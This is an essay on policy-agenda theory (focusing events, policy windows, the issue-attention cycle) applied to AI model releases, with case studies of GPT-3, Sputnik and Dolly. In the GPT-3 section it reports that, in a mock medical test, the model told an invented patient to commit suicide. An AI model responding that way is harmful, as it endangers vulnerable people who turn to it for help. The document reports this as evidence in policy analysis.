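# Focusing events, issue attention and AI capability releases

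## What are focusing events, policy windows and the issue-attention cycle?

A focusing event is an event that draws sudden attention to a problem and helps to move it onto the policy agenda, the set of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Plane crashes, oil spills and terrorist attacks are the standard examples. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, as part of a larger account of why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs had described the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem rises sharply and then fades, usually with the problem still unsolved. Both men wrote about domestic policy in the United States, such as health care, transport and pollution. A capability release is the announcement, demonstration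 or launch of an AI system that can do something earlier systems could not. It can also produce a burst of attention, which may or may not change what a government does.

### Attention, agenda and decision

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. The spill had three effects that are easy to confuse.

The oil spill got attention, which here means the notice that the press and the public give to a problem. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied such events since the 1990s, attributes much of this attention to the pictures. Broadcasters could by then send live images of oil-covered wildlife and blackened wilderness to the whole country, and Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, wonders whether the same spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier.

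The *Exxon Valdez* spill also changed the agenda. Environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often than before, and they were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided tying the problem to the *Exxon Valdez*.

Eventually there was a decision, meaning a law, rule or order that someone with authority adopts. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress.

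None of these effects guarantees the next. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention and reach the agenda, but they do not often lead to policy change, as DeLeo and colleagues point out. After the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, newspapers and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress then legislated only on harsher penalties and funding for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributes this narrow response to Congress's limited powers, since it has little control over the content of entertainment and local governments run the schools. The venue, meaning the institution that makes the decision, can therefore limit the result however much attention there is.

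Researchers measure attention and agenda separately for the same reason. In their study of disease outbreaks, DeLeo and colleagues measured media attention by counting *New York Times* stories per quarter, and the agenda by counting entries in the *Congressional Record*, the published account of what members say on the floor. They also warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anybody learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

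### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's account of how a problem in the news leads to a new law grew out of an earlier theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that the three rejected the view of policymaking as a series of stages in which a problem comes first and a solution follows. In their model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and sorted what he heard into three streams, which is why scholars call his account the multiple streams framework.

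The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about these conditions from indicators (unemployment figures, crime rates), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists inside and outside government draft, criticise and redraft, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and the national mood, by which Kingdon meant the public's preferences as elected officials perceive them.

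Policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. Kingdon called this "coupling". He used "policy window" for the short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Policy entrepreneurs do the coupling by spending time, money and reputation to persuade others that their proposal addresses the current problem. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues say in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that, within this framework, coupling would be impossible without them.

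In policymaking, the solution often comes before the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts suddenly to something else before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch, so the options that win tend to be those already developed. They also observe that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can exploit them.

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, for example, within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The national commission that investigated the attacks did not begin until more than a year later and reported well after the main policy response, so the law was hardly the product of a study of what had gone wrong.

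Some policy windows open on a schedule, such as when an election brings new people into office or a budget has to pass by a certain date. These windows are predictable, unlike those that a sudden event opens. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, applied this distinction to Canadian federal politics, using counts of issue mentions over time to examine how far the agenda was routine and how far outside events influenced it. For a policy entrepreneur, the main difference is how much warning they get. Someone who wants a line in next year's budget can plan backwards from the date, but nobody can do that for an oil spill, so the proposal and the argument connecting it to the problem must exist beforehand.

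The framework relies on metaphors that people use loosely, a weakness that matters when it is applied to a new field. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, repeats an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms but define them differently. An analyst can very easily look back at any new law and find a "window" that must have been open.

### What counts as a focusing event

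Kingdon thought that indicators seldom bring a problem to notice by themselves. Problems need "a little push", and he named three kinds: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience, as when a legislator whose child falls ill takes up the cause of that disease.

A textbook from QUT, an Australian university, gives examples of the first two. The discovery that a mentally ill woman had been wrongly held in an immigration detention centre prompted a Senate inquiry into mental health services. A photograph of a seal against blood-soaked ice built public support for the campaign against hunting baby fur seals. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive new machine that came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought such a symbol reinforces something people already vaguely sense, and seldom starts anything.

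Birkland wanted something he could count. In 1997 he defined a potential focusing event by five features, all of which have to be present:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare. Fatal car accidents happen every day, and airliner crashes do not.
- People can reasonably see it as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of greater harm in the future.
- The harm, actual or possible, falls on a definable place or on a community of interest, such as the people who fly or the people who fish a certain coast.
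- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials get no head start.

As the definition is worded, an event can have the third feature even if nobody is hurt, as long as it suggests future harm.

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. Yet it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press, so issues can also reach the agenda without an event that has all of Birkland's features. They concede that there is no clear line between an event and an indicator. When bad numbers accumulate fast enough, as with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, they can have much the same effect as a sudden shock.

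The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell on the day how much an event will matter. Birkland calls his theory "retrodictive" because it explains effects after they have appeared, and in his own work he looked for them in the two years after an event. Without the word "potential", the idea would be circular, since an event would count as focusing because the agenda moved, and the agenda would have moved because of the focusing event. With it, a researcher can list events by their features first and then see which of them had any effect. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to set off the mobilisation that goes with a change of agenda. They cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, while experience accumulated over several events did. Kingdon had seen something similar in his transport interviews, where all the mentions of aviation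 accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within a year of each other.

In the 2019 paper, which he presented as work in progress, Birkland argues that Kingdon's category is too broad and proposes dropping symbols and personal experience from it. In his view, only crises and disasters happen at a particular time and place, whereas advocates make and spread symbols constantly, and a policymaker's personal experience is better understood as a motive for entrepreneurship. He also excludes anything the main players can plan for advantage, such as a protest rally.

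Birkland quotes Tanya Heikkila and Paul Cairney, who list "major scientific breakthroughs and technological changes" among unanticipated events, alongside natural crises. He objects that these are different things, because technological change may look sudden but tends to build up over time. A striking AI demonstration fits Kingdon's broad category as a symbol, whether or not it suggests any harm. To meet Birkland's definition, it would have to be sudden and reveal a possible harm to particular people, and a company's choice of the date counts against it.

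The narrower definition is better for research because claims based on it can be shown to be false. But Birkland's proposal depends on a firmer distinction between events and symbols than his own evidence supports. He says that the *Exxon Valdez* spill drew attention largely because of symbols, the oiled animals and the unspoiled setting, and that large events become symbols as people argue over them. He answers that the event came first and gave rise to the symbols. That is a fair answer for an oil spill, but it helps less when an idea was already circulating and a minor incident provided an image of it.

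He has also given up the part of his earlier theory in which an event makes the causes of a problem clearer and so narrows the debate. September 11 widened the debate, even within the small field of aviation security. The hijackers had carried weapons through checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock, which might have confined the discussion to screening and doors. But advocates also connected the attacks to bomb detection, controls on airport employees and other long-standing concerns. People still have to supply the frame, which is the account of what kind of problem an event reveals.

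### Downs's five stages

Kingdon and Birkland are mainly concerned with how a problem gains attention, whereas Downs wanted to know how long it keeps that attention. His essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, much of which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints, starts from the surge of American concern about the environment around 1970. Attitudes had changed much faster than the environment, so worsening conditions could not explain the surge. Downs attributed it to a regular cycle with five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

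1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people have not noticed. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than they are by the time the public becomes interested.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm come next. After a dramatic series of events, or for some other reason, the public becomes frightened of the problem and also confident that society can solve it fairly soon. Downs thought the confidence especially American.
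3. The public then gradually realises what real progress would cost. Cars cause much of the smog, for instance, but millions of people like the mobility that cars give them. Part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit a great many voters.
4. Intense interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of mind, and others are bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
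5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. It does not go back to where it began, because the agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak almost always survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the 1960s "War on Poverty", which still existed after poverty had faded as a central public issue. Many of its programmes had done well, he wrote, on far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have taken.

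Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle, and he named conditions under which interest is likely to fade.

DeLeo and colleagues contrast Downs, for whom interest rises and falls, with Birkland, for whom an event can bring lasting change in institutions and attitudes. The contrast is real, but they overstate it a little, given what Downs says about the fifth stage. In both accounts, a short burst of attention can leave something permanent behind, provided somebody builds it in time. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a journal article that tested Downs's idea on the organisational activity of American government, found that this activity peaked either during the peak of public concern or immediately after it.

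That makes delay a useful tactic for opponents of change. Birkland describes politics after an event as a contest over time. Supporters of change hurry to attach their proposal to the event while the alarm lasts. Opponents may only need to slow the process until discussion moves from alarm to costs, even if they don't win the argument in the first weeks.

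## Why do AI demonstrations that harm nobody rarely act as focusing events?

An event can meet Birkland's definition by revealing possible future harm, so a laboratory demonstration of a dangerous new AI ability could count as a potential focusing event. Yet such demonstrations rarely lead to policy changes, and the lack of injuries cannot fully explain why.

Governments do sometimes act on harm that has not happened. The H5N1 strain of bird flu, which broke out in Southeast Asia in 2003, never infected more than 120 people in a year. But in DeLeo and colleagues' statistical model of American data from 1995 to 2020, about eight more human cases in a quarter went with roughly a third more entries on emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*. For SARS, another new disease of those years, an increase half that size went with nearly 700 more cases. Eight patients can hardly explain the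 reaction in Congress. The danger was that H5N1 might begin to spread through the air, and while that was still only a possibility, officials reviewed how the country would manage a health emergency and who would be liable for a vaccine. The model found no clear effect of the same cases on *New York Times* coverage, so Congress seems to have taken up the issue without much prompting from the press.

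Even visible harm often changes very little. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in September 2024. It did not change people's views on climate change or their intention to vote for politicians who want stricter climate policies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026). Congress can take up a problem without a shift in public opinion, but this finding counts against the idea that a bad enough event persuades everybody.

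*Defocusing disasters?*, by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, describes conditions under which a worse climate disaster makes policy less likely. In its economic model, a disaster makes the risk more vivid, which favours cutting emissions, but it also destroys output and leaves the government with a rebuilding bill. If that second effect is strong enough, it outweighs the first. A harmless AI demonstration has an advantage here because it doesn't strain the government's budget.

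Injuries are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a focusing event. But after a disaster, advocates of a new policy usually have people with a grievance, someone to blame and undeniable damage. They have to find substitutes for all three after a harmless demonstration.

### Who mobilises after an event

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He examined how news coverage and congressional attention related to features of the events, such as deaths and damage, and used testimony at congressional hearings to see which groups took part and what they discussed. Different types of disaster led to different politics. In a 1998 article on the same four subjects, he attributed much of this difference to groups that try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Their success depends partly on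 the policy community, the people and organisations that regularly work on the subject.

Nobody lobbies in favour of earthquakes or hurricanes, and often no organised public demands action on them either. The political scientist Peter May called such areas "policies without publics". Engineers and seismologists could still use each new earthquake to argue for research and better building standards. Hurricanes are more familiar to the public, but no comparable community pressed for prevention, and discussion after them tended to be about relief.

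Oil spills were different, because environmental groups and the oil industry were both organised before the *Exxon Valdez* hit the reef. They had been deadlocked in Congress for fourteen years, and Birkland attributes the end of the deadlock to public outrage at the highly visible damage. The environmental groups had not suffered the damage themselves, but they spoke for the coast and its animals, and they already had a bill to support when pictures of the spill appeared.

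The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted a reactor core in March 1979 but released little radiation. In Birkland's account, its effects were intangible and had less concrete results in a field that was already highly polarised. Opponents of nuclear power could say that the country had narrowly escaped catastrophe, and supporters could say that the containment building had worked. Federal regulators still tightened training and operating rules.

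Of the events in Birkland's comparison, Three Mile Island is the closest to an AI demonstration, because most of the argument was about what could have happened. The oil spill did more visible damage, but it also took place in a less polarised field, so comparing these two cases alone does not isolate the effect of visible harm.

Birkland's fourth criterion for a focusing event is that the harm falls on a definable place or community of interest, and a typical capability release does not meet it. The fishers of Prince William Sound knew very soon after the *Exxon Valdez* spill that their season was in trouble. The possible victims of an AI release might include anyone who reads a fake news story, has a bank account or works at a desk. They don't yet know that they belong to this group, and an organiser has no way to contact them as one. Kingdon made the related point that a plane crash that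 kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. Even when an AI system does begin to cause harm, the harm may be spread across many separate incidents, as with the car accidents, and so attract less attention.

When an event has victims, a legislature can also respond quickly by helping them. Congress's first law on COVID-19, which provided $8.3 billion, went from introduction to signature in two days. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven COVID-19 laws passed between March and August 2020, and find that they dealt with relief, testing, care and more flexible rules for existing programmes, but did little to prevent another pandemic. Small businesses knew they were affected and what they wanted, and when they complained about the terms of their emergency loans, Congress changed the terms within about three months. After a capability release that harms nobody, nobody needs relief,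 so the only proposals left are to prevent or prepare for future harm, and these are slower and more contentious.

All of this is inferred from disasters. A release without victims can still prompt advocacy, since the otters had advocates even though they could not lobby Congress themselves. Standing organisations can speak for people who have not been harmed yet, if the organisations exist and have something to ask for.

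### Nobody to blame yet

People who have suffered a loss usually want to know who caused it. Deborah Stone, an American political scientist, argued in 1989 that a bad condition becomes a public problem only once people see it as something that human beings caused and could change. She called the competing explanations "causal stories", and sorted them by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, gives examples of the four types:

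- In an accidental story, nobody acted on purpose and nobody meant the result. Hurricanes and floods are the usual cases.
- In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm. Cigarette makers went on selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was dangerous.
- In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but did not mean the result. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to close gaps in school achievement, and its emphasis on reading and mathematics pushed aside art, history and music.
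- In a mechanical story, the immediate cause is a machine, or a person acting like one, that carries out what somebody else designed.

Stone argued that each side uses these causal stories politically, acting as though it were looking for the true cause while trying to get officials to adopt the version that suits its own policy. It also uses the story to tell the public who the victims are and who is qualified to fix the problem.

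The chapter's example of a mechanical cause is an event that killed nobody. In January 2018 the state of Hawaii sent a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and residents and tourists panicked. A person had made the mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. The head of the state's emergency management agency resigned that month. Everybody with a phone could see that a system meant to warn of real attacks had failed.

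The false alarm in Hawaii suggests that visible failure can have some of the same political effects as visible harm. Most capability releases involve neither. When a company shows a model solving a problem that earlier models could not, the model has worked as its developers hoped. A critic who wants to blame somebody has to argue that the success reflects a failure, perhaps of the company's caution or of the government's foresight. The Soviet satellite Sputnik harmed nobody but was still a focusing event, and Americans could blame their own government for letting a rival get ahead.

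An ordinary AI release causes no damage, so officials are under little pressure to choose among competing stories about who is to blame. Critics can tell something close to an intentional story, in which the company knows the danger and goes ahead for profit. The developer can answer that any harm would come from criminals who misuse the product, or tell an inadvertent story about a useful tool with side effects. The mechanical story fits AI almost literally, since the textbook chapter applies it to things that humans have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain results. As in Hawaii, that story leaves room for argument over whether the designer, the operator or the machine was at fault.

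According to DeLeo and colleagues, claims that nobody could have foreseen an event are consistently influential, because they let the people responsible attribute the harm to chance. An AI company that publishes a long assessment of what its model might do wrong gives up some of that defence if a disaster follows. On the day of the release, however, the same assessment may make the company look careful.

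Stone's categories are a way to interpret political arguments and do not predict which argument will win, so applying them to AI releases is an interpretation. The best-supported claim is that officials look for a culprit after a visible failure, but the evidence for it comes from other fields.

### Harm that experts have to infer

Anyone who saw the pictures from Alaska could tell that something had gone wrong. But a demonstration that an AI system can find security flaws, for example, is evidence of danger only if the ability works outside the test, someone with bad intentions gets access to it, defenders are too slow, and the resulting attack does serious damage.

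Small disagreements about each step compound into a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one expert gives each of these four steps a 90% chance of happening, given the ones before it, and another gives each 60%. Multiplied together, these give about a 66% chance of serious harm for the first expert and 13% for the second. Even if the two experts agree on every detail of the demonstration, a legislator who calls them both to a hearing will get conflicting advice.

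This mechanism cannot be decisive by itself, because bird flu also required inference. Virologists had to argue that a virus that rarely infected people might change into one that spread among them. But they could point to sick patients, a death rate and earlier influenza pandemics, including the one of 1918, and public health agencies were already responsible for such threats. People who warn of an unprecedented AI catastrophe have a harder task because they have no earlier case to point to and often no agency that is clearly responsible. Possible harm may still be enough to prompt action when the inference is short and officials trust the people making it. In 2026, for example, the US government acted on Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before any visible disaster.

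People need much less inference to see the benefits of a release. Users can try the system the same day, or at least see what it does for others, and investors and business customers can start planning. An oil spill, by contrast, doesn't give the oil company's customers a better product. In Downs's cycle, the public becomes alarmed before it notices how many people benefit from the source of the problem. A capability release reverses that order, so by the time anybody proposes a restriction, there may already be a constituency that would lose something by it.

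Disaster research offers little evidence about this reversal, because disasters don't usually bring benefits. Evidence for this mechanism, as for some others, therefore has to come from AI, and the early history of GPT-3, discussed below, provides some.

### Sudden for whom?

An AI release usually looks more sudden to people who have not been following the subject. Researchers read technical papers, see earlier versions and sometimes test a system before its launch. By the time the public hears of it, many of them are no longer surprised, and they may well tell reporters that the new system is an incremental improvement. They may be right about the engineering, but the improvement may still matter a great deal to everybody else.

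DeLeo and colleagues describe a similar gap between when officials learned of COVID-19 and when the public paid attention to it. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and the first *New York Times* report appeared on January 6. American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public, and most Americans probably paid little attention until February or March.

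The developer knows the most about an AI release and may have known about the new ability for months. It can choose the date, prepare the examples and write the first description that journalists read. Officials may have been briefed beforehand, or they may learn of the system from the public announcement. In the second case, the release technically meets Birkland's fifth criterion, that policymakers and the public should find out at the same time. But that criterion is useful to advocates of change because nobody has had time to prepare a reassuring account, and here the developer has had time.

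COVID-19 dominated the agenda of Congress even though it lacked suddenness and simultaneity. DeLeo and colleagues found that harm was the only criterion it fully met. The criteria therefore do not carry equal weight, and an AI release that was only fairly sudden would have little trouble getting attention if it had also killed people.

### Can a series of releases add up?

Leading AI developers now release new models several times a year, most of them with an announcement that the model has broken some record. To a busy legislator, another release is therefore a very common event, even if the model is unique in doing something no machine has done before. Plane crashes stay rare partly because engineers and regulators work to prevent them, whereas AI companies try to release models as often as they can.

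Frequent events might make people pay less attention, or they might add up to something larger. DeLeo and colleagues developed a way to analyze this accumulation for disease, based on how quickly the signs of a problem build up and how long its effects last. The small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s built up slowly and ended soon, and American policymakers mostly ignored them. Bird flu also built up slowly but lasted for years, and officials used the time to prepare. SARS spread fast and was mostly contained within months, which is the usual pattern for a focusing event, and they would expect little policy learning from it. COVID-19 spread fast and lasted, so people came to treat a long series of infections as a single event, and it opened several policy windows in turn.

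A series of AI releases differs from COVID-19 in what accumulates, although new abilities also arrive quickly and with no end in sight. Every case of a disease is a sick person. The corresponding numbers in AI are usually benchmark results, which are scores on standard tests of what a system can do, and many of the people who read them see a rise as good news. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that during the pandemic the public responded more to milestones, such as the hundred-thousandth death, than to daily counts. A model passing 90% on a benchmark is also a milestone, but few people outside the field would know what to feel about it.

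The typology would fit AI better if applied to measures of harm, such as money lost to AI-assisted fraud. If that harm rose quickly and stayed high, it could well resemble a long-duration event. But then the harm would be moving the agenda, and the releases would help explain the harm.

Harmless AI releases still offer a chance to prepare. Birkland's later research on aviation security found that the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had already prompted debate about many ideas, which were then available when the September 11 attacks came. A run of harmless AI releases could likewise help build up a supply of proposals, since each one gives specialists an occasion to draft and debate them. This work would have little effect on the agenda until something else created an opportunity for policy change.

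*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the flood of information, misinformation and polarisation around COVID-19 has weakened later focusing events and the stories advocates tell about them. The study used Google search data to track public interest over one year for each of three groups of hurricanes: six from before the pandemic, six from during it and six from after it. Interest was significantly lower both during and after the pandemic.

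The explanation for the drop in interest is much less certain than the drop itself. Each group had only six storms, so one exceptionally destructive hurricane could have a large effect on the comparison, and other things changed over those years besides the pandemic. The study also measured attention, through searches, so it cannot show that Congress took hurricanes less seriously.

The hurricane study isn't evidence that people tire of AI announcements. Hurricanes also happened every year before 2020, so the supposed cause of the numbness is a damaged information environment, and repetition has little to do with it. If that environment numbed people to events in general, it should have muted the response to AI too, but ChatGPT got enormous public attention after OpenAI released it in November 2022. One exception doesn't refute the idea, and people may tire of AI announcements for other reasons.

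Research on news coverage suggests that earlier AI releases could help or hinder coverage of a new one. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* reports on work by Amber Boydstun and her colleagues, who compared pairs of similar events, only one of which set off at least a week of very heavy coverage. They describe three ingredients: "heat", the dramatic event or discovery; "fuel", which includes similar items in recent news and current debates that give the event a resonant frame; and "oxygen", the space available on the news agenda and attention from outside the news. Last month's AI release can serve as fuel for this month's. If three companies announce models in the same week, they also compete for the same oxygen.

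### GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is a useful test case because it amazed many people and did no widely visible damage at the time. OpenAI described it in a paper at the end of May 2020, and in June opened a private test in which approved developers could send the model text and get text back. By July, developers were posting their results on Twitter, including working web-page code that the model had written from a plain-English description. In September, the *Guardian* published an essay by GPT-3 on why humans had nothing to fear from robots, which the newspaper's editors had assembled from eight outputs.

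GPT-3's arrival was more or less sudden for newspaper readers, but for specialists it continued a trend. The previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers had published evidence that language models improved predictably as they grew, so people who followed the subject had reason to expect that a much bigger one would be better. The GPT-3 paper also came out weeks before most of the demonstrations that made the model famous.

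GPT-3 was rare by almost any standard, at about ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. But OpenAI had also warned about its predecessor, GPT-2. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and that November it released the model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the warning about GPT-3 could point to that earlier case.

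OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the model's likely misuses. In one experiment, people trying to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by human journalists were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. With a deliberately poor model, they were right about 86% of the time. In October, the French health company Nabla tried GPT-3 in a mock medical conversation. When an invented patient asked whether to commit suicide, GPT-3 answered that it thought the patient should. The test clearly showed a danger, but because the patient wasn't real, there was no family, lawsuit or inquest.

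Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. That August, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models, wrote that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that the model made silly mistakes. A legislator who followed the discussion could reasonably have concluded either that GPT-3 was a serious threat to public debate or that it was overrated.

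GPT-3 clearly did not meet the concentration criterion, because misinformation and spam could reach anybody, and no town, industry or group of patients had particular reason to organise against it. The people with the most immediate interest in it wanted access. By March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using the model, which was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

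GPT-3 only partly met the criterion of simultaneous knowledge, which requires the public and officials to learn of an event at the same time. The paper was public, and officials do not seem to have learned of the model before other citizens did. But most people could not use GPT-3 and depended on examples chosen by approved testers, many of whom were enthusiasts or had products in mind. The restricted access also made it harder to blame OpenAI, which could present itself as taking precautions.

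GPT-3 seems to have had little influence on the legislation of the following months. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law in January 2021, but its sponsors had introduced a version in March 2020, before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and it was mainly about coordinating and funding research. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems by their use and had no separate category for general-purpose models. It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 affected the agenda in some smaller way. Finding out would require counting mentions in the *Congressional Record*, as DeLeo and colleagues did for diseases.

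GPT-3 provides evidence from AI for some of the mechanisms. Specialists knew about it first, experts publicly disagreed about the danger, and commercial benefits arrived while the harms were still mostly hypothetical. The case shows that these conditions existed, but not that they kept GPT-3 off the agenda. The ideas that victims and blame are important and that audiences go numb are still inferred from disasters. Applying findings about disasters to AI requires caution because focusing events work differently in different policy areas and, as *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* points out, few researchers have studied their dynamics.

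Timing is a rival explanation for the silence in Washington. Between March and June 2020, members of Congress worked mostly from home. DeLeo and colleagues count three series of votes in that period, all on COVID-19, with other legislative business postponed until late in the year. The remaining attention went to policing and race, natural disasters and a Supreme Court nomination. In Boydstun's terms, there was very little oxygen for other issues. Congress might have given little attention that summer even to a language model that had done real damage to a few dozen people.

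## Have demonstrations that harmed nobody ever opened a policy window?

Governments have sometimes acted within weeks of a technical demonstration that hurt nobody, though GPT-3 had little effect on legislation. The first Soviet satellite in 1957, the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997 and experiments with bird flu in 2011 all preceded new American policy. The nearest equivalents in AI are AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017 and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In all of these cases some of the policy was already under way, so it is harder to tell how much the demonstration changed.

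### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower was puzzled by the alarm that followed. "It's certainly not going to drop on their heads," he told his science advisers, as Wolfensberger (2007) recounts in *From Sputnik to the Moon*.

Congress was more worried about the rocket than the satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably send a nuclear warhead to an American city, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee told his constituents so the next day. Americans already feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Eisenhower conceded that the rocket was powerful enough, but pointed out that the Soviets still had to solve the problems of re-entry and accuracy. The prevailing frame was a race that the United States was losing. Wolfensberger doubts that the country would have reacted the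 same way if an ally such as Britain had reached space first.

The first congressional hearings began on November 4, a month after the launch and a day after a second Sputnik went up with a dog aboard. On December 6, the rocket carrying the first American satellite exploded on liftoff, which gave critics a visible failure at home.

Several proposals for a space programme then competed. Some senators wanted to give it to the Atomic Energy Commission, and others to a new department of science. Eisenhower at first preferred to leave it with the military, because the only practical use he could foresee was a spy satellite. His science adviser, James Killian, and Vice President Richard Nixon argued for a civilian programme. Killian proposed to build it out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915. Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April 1958. Both houses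 approved the final version, which created NASA, on July 16, and he signed it on July 29.

By then the public was paying little attention to the subject, according to Wolfensberger. The law passed anyway, because Congress had set up special committees and received a bill while the alarm was still fresh. The United States would have launched satellites without Sputnik, since it had already scheduled a test for December 1957 and a fully equipped satellite for the following March. Sputnik's influence is clearer in the speed of the reorganisation and the decision to create a civilian agency.

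The National Defense Education Act of 1958 is a better example of coupling. For years the Senate had passed bills to give federal money to schools, and they had all died in the House of Representatives. Soon after Sputnik's launch, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, wrote to its chairman that this was their opportunity. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an oral-history interview, McClure recalls how the committee's staff collected suggestions from scientific societies and had a bill by January. He also invented the title, which he thought was hard to attack but horrible, since education had little to do with building battleships.

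When opponents called federal aid socialism, supporters of the National Defense Education Act could cite the testimony of Edward Teller, a physicist famous for his work on the hydrogen bomb. In the House, the bill's managers let the debate narrow to whether students should receive scholarships or loans. They then gave up the scholarships, and the rest of the bill passed with little scrutiny. Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1958, eleven months after the launch of Sputnik.

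The education lobby had mainly wanted new school buildings and higher pay for teachers. The act instead provided student loans and money for science, mathematics and foreign languages, which fitted the frame of a race with the Soviet Union. The policy window helped the lobby establish the principle of federal aid but changed what the aid was for.

McClure was describing his own achievement 25 years later, although he admitted that somebody else would probably have had the same idea within a week. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012) shows that Eisenhower had already set up a committee on the shortage of scientists in 1953 and a larger one in 1956. Sputnik helped a familiar proposal get through the House. Eisenhower regarded the act as temporary, but Johanningmeier finds that schools continued to receive federal money once the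 act had made it available to them.

Sputnik also led Congress to create permanent space committees in both houses. When the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961, the House committee held an emergency meeting the next day. Six weeks later, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. Gagarin's flight also harmed nobody, but Wolfensberger cites the historian Michael Beschloss, who attributes Kennedy's request partly to the failed invasion of Cuba in April.

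### Dolly

On the weekend of February 22, 1997, news broke that scientists in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. The following Monday, President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a report within 90 days, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). On March 4, he banned the use of federal money for cloning human beings.

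People could see without expert help that a cloned sheep might lead to a cloned baby. Clinton presented the issue mainly as a moral one, saying that a discovery touching on human creation was a matter of morality and spirituality as well as science (*Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, Los Angeles Times). In June, the commission added the more practical objection that trying to clone a person would be premature and unacceptably risky. Clinton accepted its advice and announced a bill to outlaw the practice (*President's Bill Would Prohibit Human Cloning*, Human Genome News, 1997).

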